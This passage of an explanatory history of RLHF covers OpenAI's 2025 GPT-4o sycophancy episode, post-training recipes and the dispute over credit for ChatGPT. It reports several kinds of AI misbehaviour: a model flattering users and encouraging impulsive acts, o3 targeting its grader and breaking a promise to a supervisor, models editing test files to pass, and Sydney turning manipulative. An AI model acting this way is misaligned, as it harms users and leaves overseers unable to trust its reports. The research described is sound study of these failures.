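| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm from malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No release test tracked sycophancy |
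| A/B tests, which give some users the new version | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease, and it released the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test couldn't have served as an independent check. It measured users' choices and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are close to what the training had just rewarded. It also drew on the same kind of people as the training did, which Ziegler and colleagues had warned against in 2019.

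Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI tested several versions and that one, known internally as HH, did best with users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and according to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says instead that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people raised doubts, but measurements of users' reactions outweighed them.

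OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, to reduce the damage quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

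OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was one of the versions Altman had in mind when he wrote that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding, so the rollback removed the worst update but left some of the sycophancy.

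OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but this had little effect because a stronger training signal rewarded sycophancy and no test checked whether the model followed the rule.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The episode shows that a change in post-training can make a model much more sycophantic, but not that human feedback creates the tendency. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short self-descriptions by imaginary users, followed by questions on which such a user would probably have a view. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would like. The tendency was present before reinforcement learning, which did not remove it.

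Base models would obviously tend to echo a user's opinions, since people who talk to each other in ordinary writing often share opinions. But the result may depend on the base model. When nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's base models in 2023, the models showed little or no sycophancy at any size, while some of the company's fine-tuned models did.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that all of them were sycophantic. In existing preference data, responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more agreeable. So ordinary comparisons by paid workers can also reward sycophancy, without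 any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from customers.

Under the formula for penalized training, both the base model's tendencies and the rewards can contribute. For the April episode, the change in rewards is the more plausible explanation, because an old tendency in the base model can't easily explain a sudden change between two updates of the same product. However, OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams blamed the episode on too much weight given to exchanges that users liked, which is more definite than the company's public account of several changes acting together.

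### From thumbs to return visits

Users can rate a single reply with a thumbs up, but a company also wants to know whether they come back. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Turley says on the podcast that OpenAI does not try to maximize time spent, because a better assistant finishes the job sooner. He says it does care about long-term retention as a sign of value. The company told the two reporters that it aims for "healthy engagement".

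Return visits are a better sign of value for some users than for others. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use the chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that it harmed them. But a company that judges its chatbot by return visits would count these users as successes either way.

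Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

GPT-5 was less validating, and outside researchers found that it handled signs of mental illness better. Some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals of the Code Orange included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

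In December 2025, Altman issued a "code red" memo. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans and other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman also called for "better use of user signals", seven months after the company had blamed such signals for part of the April failure. The phrase doesn't prove that OpenAI repeated the mistake, because better use could mean giving the signals less influence over tone.

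The delay to advertising was short, and by August 2026 ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). A year earlier, Turley had argued in the podcast that OpenAI had the right incentives because people use ChatGPT to get things done. Advertising weakens that argument, since a company can usually show more ads to people who stay longer, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has changed what it trains for.

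State governments now argue that ChatGPT's agreeable manner was deliberate. Florida sued in June 2026, claiming that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscriptions (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). According to PPC Land, the complaint also uses OpenAI's explanation of April 2025 against the company. Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They mainly charge that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users and encouraged dependence (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California followed in November with a suit alleging deceptive safety claims and dangerous models (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

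OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also conceded that no system is perfect and said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI had introduced a version for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, though the states doubt it is any safer.

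The public record supports only part of these allegations. OpenAI trained on signs of users' approval and, despite its own testers' doubts, released a version that more people returned to. But choosing a measure that rewards flattery doesn't show that OpenAI set out to flatter users, and the company withdrew the update within days.

### Did commerce distort the method or make it work?

One reading of this history is that researchers developed preference learning as a safety method, to get models to do what people intend, and a company under pressure to grow turned it into a way of pleasing customers. The April update, the return rates and the Code Orange memo all fit this reading.

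On the other reading, commercial products supplied data that the method had lacked. GPT-3 performed slightly better when trained on Ouyang and colleagues' 13,000 demonstration prompts than on a million examples from public datasets, partly because OpenAI knew what its customers asked for. In 2024, Patel suggested to Schulman that GPT-4 had gained about 100 Elo points since its release, enough to win roughly 64% of comparisons with the original version. Schulman credited most of the gain to post-training. Among the reasons, he listed repeated rounds of deploying models and collecting new data, which no laboratory without a popular product could have done on the same scale.

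The second reading is more convincing for prompts and the first for rewards. A customer's request shows what people want help with, whether or not they enjoy the answer. A thumbs up records enjoyment as well as usefulness, and the two are most likely to differ when the answer is about the user. Elo scores based on people's choices between answers have the same weakness, so part of that 100-point gain may reflect more enjoyable answers rather than more useful ones.

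The method was flawed before customers got involved, though even the first reading assumes otherwise. Lowe told Arize that a system trained on human rankings is literally learning to produce "outputs that sound good to humans", and this was already a problem in 2019, when paid labelers rewarded copied summaries. But OpenAI could train those labelers, check their work and rewrite their instructions, and the labelers had no reason to care whether a summary flattered them. OpenAI can't supervise hundreds of millions of users that way, and many of them ask about themselves, so they may prefer flattering answers.

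## What the name RLHF covers, and what current training keeps

People have used the name RLHF in two senses for years. The broad sense covers training that uses human judgments of a model's outputs, including customers' thumbs-up clicks. The narrow sense requires comparisons, so it excludes clicks on a single reply. Current models also go through a good deal of training that fits neither sense.

### How the name came about

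Christiano and colleagues did not call their method RLHF in 2017. Earlier researchers who trained agents on people's reactions had spoken of human rewards, and they disagreed about what such a reward meant. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, TAMER's designers treated a person's score as an estimate of how good an action was, assuming the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. In COACH, a later system, the designers treated it as a judgment of whether the action was better than what the agent usually did. Under this second interpretation, it makes sense to praise a poor move by an unskilled agent if it is better than the agent's usual moves.

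Researchers adopted the word "preferences" as they turned to comparisons, and both the 2017 paper and Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper have "human preferences" in their titles. Stiennon and colleagues changed this to "human feedback" in their 2020 title, though they still wrote of "human preferences" in the abstract. The new phrase could cover more than preferences. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an OpenAI blog post about the same work, the researchers said they were exploring other types of feedback, including demonstrations, edits and explanations. If a demonstration is feedback, supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers is also learning from human feedback.

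The earliest paper that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for the term RLHF is Askell and colleagues' December 2021 description of Anthropic's first assistant. Askell and colleagues spelled out "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" and cited the 2017 paper for it, so researchers were already applying the name to earlier work before OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper. People at the laboratories may have used the term among themselves even earlier. Askell and colleagues trained models to predict preferences and mentioned RLHF as a possible use for them, but did no reinforcement learning of this kind themselves.

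The name became common in 2022. In March, Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF "an important building block" in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, and in April Bai and colleagues put the full phrase in a title. Outsiders adopted the name and also traced the method to earlier papers. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, dates RLHF's arrival to InstructGPT but also calls InstructGPT the culmination of a series of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021.

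After ChatGPT came out, many people used "RLHF" for nearly everything that happens to a model after pretraining. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated as recently as November 2026, Lambert (2025) recalls that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in the field in early 2023. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which Lambert calls "the term of art for related methods" in the preface to the print edition, Manning's *The RLHF Book*.

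### What counts as RLHF

Even people describing the same procedure differ on how much of it they call RLHF. Lambert describes RLHF as a three-step pipeline that starts with supervised fine-tuning, but elsewhere in the book uses the name for the third step alone. Bai and colleagues wrote that they applied "preference modeling and reinforcement learning from human feedback", as if training the reward model were separate from RLHF.

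How broadly RLHF is defined affects which training stage gets the credit. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". The comparison refers to labelers' preference for the smallest InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3. But the small model had also learned from demonstrations. The statement is accurate if RLHF means the whole pipeline, but if it means only reinforcement learning against a reward model, part of the improvement should be credited to supervised fine-tuning.

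In the narrow sense, RLHF requires human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning, while the broad sense requires only human judgments of outputs.

| Method | RLHF in the narrow sense? | RLHF in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating samples that people rated highly | No, there is no reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Imitating samples that a reward model scored highly (rejection sampling) | No, there is no reinforcement learning | Yes, if human judgments trained the reward model |
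| Giving users the best of *n* samples | No, the language model doesn't change | No, although training the reward model may use human judgments |
| Direct preference optimization on human comparisons | No, there is no reward model or reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on AI comparisons | No, a model does the judging | Only indirectly, if human judgments shaped the AI judge |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | No, a program does the judging | No |

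In both rejection sampling and best-of-*n* selection, the model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If one answer in ten is excellent and the reward model always scores excellent answers highest, the best of 16 will be excellent about 81% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$. Best-of-*n* selection repeats this process for every user, while in rejection sampling developers do it during training and fine-tune the model on the selected answers, so that it writes such answers more often on the first try.

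Experts disagree about which methods count as RLHF. Lambert calls rejection sampling "the most basic RLHF technique", although it trains the model only by imitation. Kaufmann and colleagues also count methods that optimize a policy directly from human feedback without learning a reward, which would include direct preference optimization (DPO). Lambert puts DPO beside RLHF in a larger category called preference fine-tuning. The disagreement is partly about whether to classify methods by goal or by procedure, because DPO optimizes the same penalized objective as RLHF but uses a different procedure.

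Kaufmann and colleagues define feedback broadly, including corrections, advice, remarks in ordinary language and unintentional signals. But they limit their survey to work in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. By that standard, training that combines human judgments with automatic tests falls outside the field.

AI feedback is the hardest case to classify. Constitutional AI replaced human judgments of harm with an AI's but kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and Lambert lists it among the uses of RLHF. But changing the judge matters more than changing the algorithm would for the claim that alignment methods work because they learn human preferences, since someone has to check whether the AI's choices match what people would choose.

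### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the reward model as well as the labeler. A program checks the model's output, either by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on its code. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The rest of the process resembles InstructGPT's third step. But according to Real Python's glossary entry *reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)*, developers usually combine verifiable rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO.

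The two algorithms are close relatives. Both need to know whether an answer did better or worse than expected. PPO normally trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. In GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the average of those attempts serves as the expectation. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

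Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

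GRPO still compares outputs, but the comparison here doesn't use human opinions. A learned preference model isn't needed, because when the answer is known to be 12, nobody has to predict whether labelers would prefer it to 13. A checker also avoids the errors that reward models make as optimization continues and outputs become unlike their training data. But a checker measures only what its author thought to test, so code can pass every test and still be unreadable.

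In their 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues hid the Atari score from their agent. Verifiable rewards reverse this in one respect, because developers train the model directly on a score. Their method is closer to the ordinary reinforcement learning that the 2017 researchers used as a baseline than to the method those researchers proposed.

### From Llama 2 to the models of 2026

After ChatGPT, many companies doubted that they needed more than supervised fine-tuning. Lambert, who has built several openly released models, recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. Cost was part of the reason, since open research groups couldn't afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Meta did use RLHF, first for Llama 2 and then for Llama 3. Its Llama 2 report documents five RLHF steps, compared with one in InstructGPT's standard recipe. Lambert says the Llama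 3.1 report gave outsiders their first substantial hints of how complex large-scale post-training had become.

*Tülu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have clearer recipes. Lambert, who worked on *Tülu 3*, gives these approximate figures for both.

| Model and stage | Where the training signal comes from | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3: supervised fine-tuning | Mostly answers written by other models, such as GPT-4o | 1 million examples |
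| Tülu 3: preference training | Comparisons between its own outputs and other models' | 1 million pairs |
| Tülu 3: reinforcement learning | Automatic checks | 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1: supervised "cold start" | Filtered reasoning from an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning | More than 100,000 samples |
| DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning | Automatic checks | Repeated passes until scores stopped improving |
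| DeepSeek-R1: supervised fine-tuning | Selected answers, mostly from the model just trained | 800,000 samples |
| DeepSeek-R1: final reinforcement learning | Automatic checks for reasoning; preference reward models for other requests | No figure given |

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for its last stage. The paper's preference stage used about thirty times as many pairs as InstructGPT's reward model had prompts. Given what Lambert says about budgets, language models almost certainly judged most of those pairs. People still contribute, but they do much of their work before training starts, in choosing prompts and in whatever taught the other models to write good answers.

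DeepSeek-R1's training uses preference rewards only in the last of its four stages, alongside the automatic checks. The third stage, rejection sampling, has 800,000 samples. About three quarters are reasoning problems, and the remaining 200,000 or so are general requests, which made up nearly all of InstructGPT's work. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same order.

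The amount of reinforcement learning has also grown. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) on it for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. For InstructGPT, the share was about 1.6%. In December 2025 the Allen Institute released Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning had run for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. In 2026 a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning can take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

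In the newest recipes, developers begin with general supervised fine-tuning, then make several copies of the model and train each as a specialist in one field, with more fine-tuning and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Finally, one student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each next token. This step is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

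Lambert traces the modern version of this step to Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Unlike InstructGPT's outline, none of these includes a main stage for human comparisons, though a developer could use such comparisons to train a specialist in conversation. The final model would then learn the specialist's skills by imitating it, without ever being scored on human preferences itself.

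### What the closed laboratories disclose

Lambert writes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Lambert describes ChatGPT and Claude in 2026 as products of many rounds of training, but there are no stage-by-stage figures for either model to compare with those for *Tülu 3*.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several findings about reinforcement learning from laboratories' system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit it. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's outputs. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes,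 even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easier to cheat on from those that are harder, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues also cite OpenAI's card for a preview of GPT-5.6 as evidence that models reason about their graders during training.

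These findings confirm that automated graders score the models during reinforcement learning, but don't show how many human comparisons the companies collected or how they divided the grading among programs, AI judges and reward models trained on people's choices.

### A model that sides with its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader.

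They fine-tuned two copies of a model on about 9,000 invented documents each, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader favored one way of writing Python code, and users favored another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The styles were equally correct, and the documents never showed a model acting on anyone's preference. The researchers then measured

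$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of a style when the grader favors it} - \text{rate when users favor it}$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of one. For most of their results, the researchers used a version based on odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to change. They included a rival with an opposing preference because a simpler test had failed: when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to act as if everyone else shared it.

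They tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version to cover every style and pair of parties. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between pairs that excluded the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

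The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

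The late version broke promises at about the same rate before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to do so. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The 9% is therefore more troubling, since the model seems to have kept its word mainly because it expected a reward.

The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The method was less reliable for a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader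 in three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that the main cause is reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests. Working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any task, so varied training should reinforce it. Their study didn't isolate this cause, because it followed only one run and had no comparison model trained purely on human preferences. Most of the tasks were short, and the versions of o3 they tested were not the one customers used. A reward model trained on human choices is also a grader, so in principle a model could learn to target what it rewards too.

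Still, the result shows a different problem from the copied summaries of 2019. Nothing suggests that GPT-2 modeled who was judging it, whereas the late version of o3 sometimes reasoned explicitly about its grader. When asked for a random odd number, it reasoned from a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. If a model has learned to look for the grader, its behavior can change without any new training whenever it infers something different about the grader, so its good behavior would be poor evidence that it had learned anyone's preferences.

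### What remains of the 2017 method

Reinforcement learning on a model's own output, which Christiano and colleagues took from existing work on robots and games, has grown more than any other part of the 2017 method. The reward learned from human comparisons has become a smaller part of training. It is still used most clearly where no program can check the answer, as in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1. Developers who replace the human judges with AI can still keep the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss and the reward model.

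Agent training has brought back long episodes, which chat training had removed. A coding agent edits a file, sees what happens and decides what to do next, so training again involves working out which of many actions led to the final reward. That reward now often comes from tests instead of people watching clips.

Lambert argues for more continuity than this, writing that the newer methods "build extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF", and expects people to see RLHF as the step that led companies to invest in reinforcement learning for language models. This is plausible, because a system that samples answers from a large model, scores them and updates the model needs much the same engineering whatever produces the score. But most of that engineering comes from the language work that began in 2019.

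The broad sense of RLHF still describes part of how developers train current assistants, especially their tone and how they handle requests with no single right answer. The term "human feedback" mostly no longer describes training in mathematics and programming, where people choose the problems and write many of the tests but usually don't read the answers the model learns from.

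## The dispute over credit for chat assistants

ChatGPT's success made the history of RLHF a question of blame as well as credit. Several of the people who developed the method did so because they feared that advanced AI could escape human control. Some people who share this fear think that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so for them a share of the credit for ChatGPT is nothing to be proud of. Their argument has three premises:

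1. Researchers concerned with AI safety developed RLHF.
2. ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 mainly because of RLHF.
3. Without that research, no comparable assistant would have appeared as soon.

They conclude that safety research caused the boom in AI investment, which also requires them to assume that ChatGPT set it off. People who welcome chat assistants can use the same premises to praise the researchers.

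### From a 2015 post to a product

Christiano published his own account in early 2023. He had first written in 2015 about having people judge an AI system's actions and training it to take the ones they rated highly, which he expected to be the simplest plausible way to align it. He also expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so these deeper problems didn't interest them. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on solutions to them.

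When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered simulating the human feedback with a program. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

Christiano turned to language almost at once. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, helped him build a prototype. It used LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time, and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, and later judged his schedule too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

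Geoffrey Irving also joined OpenAI in mid-2017, and was even more convinced that language was the right thing to work on. He wanted to begin with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In 2018 he started the larger team that ran the 2019 experiments on GPT-2. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved its work on summaries until the method seemed ready for use in products. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's. Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the original team.

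Christiano's account is the best evidence that chat assistants inherited their method from earlier preference learning. OpenAI's researchers intended to apply the method to language models before GPT-2 existed, and many of the same people did the work. Christiano was defending his own record, but someone doing that would not invent a failed prototype and a missed schedule.

The account also supports the first premise if "developed" means making the method work on language models. The premise is weaker as a claim about invention, because Akrour and colleagues had robot swarms in mind, and Jaques and colleagues first used the penalty for drifting to keep melodies musical.

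### Christiano and Habryka

Christiano was answering people who thought RLHF research had done harm by making AI more profitable. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten, and that it had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

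Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, was baffled. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. He believed ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Habryka also denied that someone else would have done the same work anyway. He wrote that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. (The gap was actually two and a half years, which slightly strengthens his argument.) He also complained of inconsistency, saying that for two years defenders of RLHF had told him that it wouldn't matter much commercially, and also that it might not happen without them.

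Christiano thought other changes mattered much more. OpenAI had made ChatGPT easy to try and trained it to talk directly with users, while the earlier models were meant for developers. The public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that if ChatGPT hadn't made people notice this progress, GPT-4 probably would have.

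Christiano also denied that RLHF depended on his team. Schulman had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and Christiano was confident that Schulman would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

Habryka thought the claim about imitation was probably the main point of disagreement. He thought good example conversations would be much harder to produce, and that training on them would give developers less control over details. In particular, they would struggle to stop a model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He didn't find Schulman a convincing independent example, because he believed Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it sped up commercialization. He wanted to see examples from teams that Christiano had not influenced.

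Christiano answered that written examples specify the desired behavior in finer detail, and that supervised fine-tuning "is worse" for other reasons. He said earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. He also thought Schulman wanted to make useful things and probably wouldn't have held back.

### What ten billion dollars means

At first Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to spend and the success of transformers. He argued that if every such cause got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the investment to be explained.

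Habryka then showed his calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these estimates, the success of products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that.

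Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was counting so broadly. An increase of 2% to 5% in total investment seemed plausible to him, and he even corrected his own earlier objection. If independent causes push investment up or down by typical amounts $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, the typical variation in the total is

$$s_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

Some causes push up while others push down, so a hundred causes with a $10 billion effect each typically produce a variation of $100 billion, not $1 trillion. The accounts can therefore still balance even if many events each had a $10 billion effect.

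They still differed about how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly into building advanced AI and he worried about the race between companies. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. These guesses show that the two men had nearly settled their argument about money and still disagreed mostly about how much harm a given dollar did and how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

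### What changed after GPT-3

The second premise leaves out that OpenAI also replaced the base model between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022 and that his team quickly found it good at helping with code. People who compare ChatGPT with the GPT-3 of 2020 therefore credit RLHF with two years of improvements in pretraining. The premise is easy to believe because OpenAI described ChatGPT's training as RLHF.

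A fairer comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI offered through its API. OpenAI trained the first to imitate model outputs that people had rated highly. It trained the second with PPO against a reward model and released it days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting that the second was only modestly better.

This helps his case less than it first appears to, because both models learned from human judgments of outputs. In the broad sense of the term, both were trained with RLHF. The comparison therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to human feedback, and provides little evidence about the value of human feedback itself. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, so even the modest gap between them may have had other causes.

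Measures of average quality can also miss the failures that matter most to a company. One participant in the exchange guessed that reinforcement learning does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. Suppose one version of a chatbot says something appalling in one conversation out of 1,000, and another in one out of 100,000. Testers who compare a few hundred answers would hardly notice the difference. At a million conversations a day, the first version would cause 1,000 incidents and the second would cause ten, so a company might release only the second.

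Schulman, who knew the work best, took a position between the two in 2024. He told Patel that imitation could have come "pretty close", but not with a single round of human-written examples, because people write things that a model can't reproduce exactly. Developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which he said begins to resemble reinforcement learning. He also said that the instruction-following model released shortly before ChatGPT would have been decently close if someone had given it a chat interface. It wrote well but was worse than ChatGPT at facts and at recognizing its own limits. Since OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning too, its shortcomings must have come from something else, most likely the lack of conversational data.

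Later experiments have not settled the dispute. In Google DeepMind's tests, supervised fine-tuning alone reproduced most of Gemini's safety behavior, but Swamy and colleagues found that training on fresh samples worked clearly better. The second premise is therefore too strong if RLHF means reinforcement learning against a reward model. Habryka was closer to the truth if the term covers all of OpenAI's work with labelers, including the conversations the labelers wrote, though the new base model and free access would still deserve much of the credit.

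### Sydney as an experiment

Within weeks of this exchange, Microsoft provided what looked like a test when it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, was built on an early version of GPT-4. Users soon published conversations in which it turned hostile or manipulative. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the chatbot had rattled users months earlier.

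The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning and hurriedly fine-tuned Sydney on sample conversations. Sydney often repeated itself, as base models do. When a conversation with Sydney went wrong, it tended to get steadily worse, whereas ChatGPT usually recovered. A Microsoft manager's long public description of the safety work covered fine-tuning and filters but never mentioned reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing this version of GPT-4 without more training.

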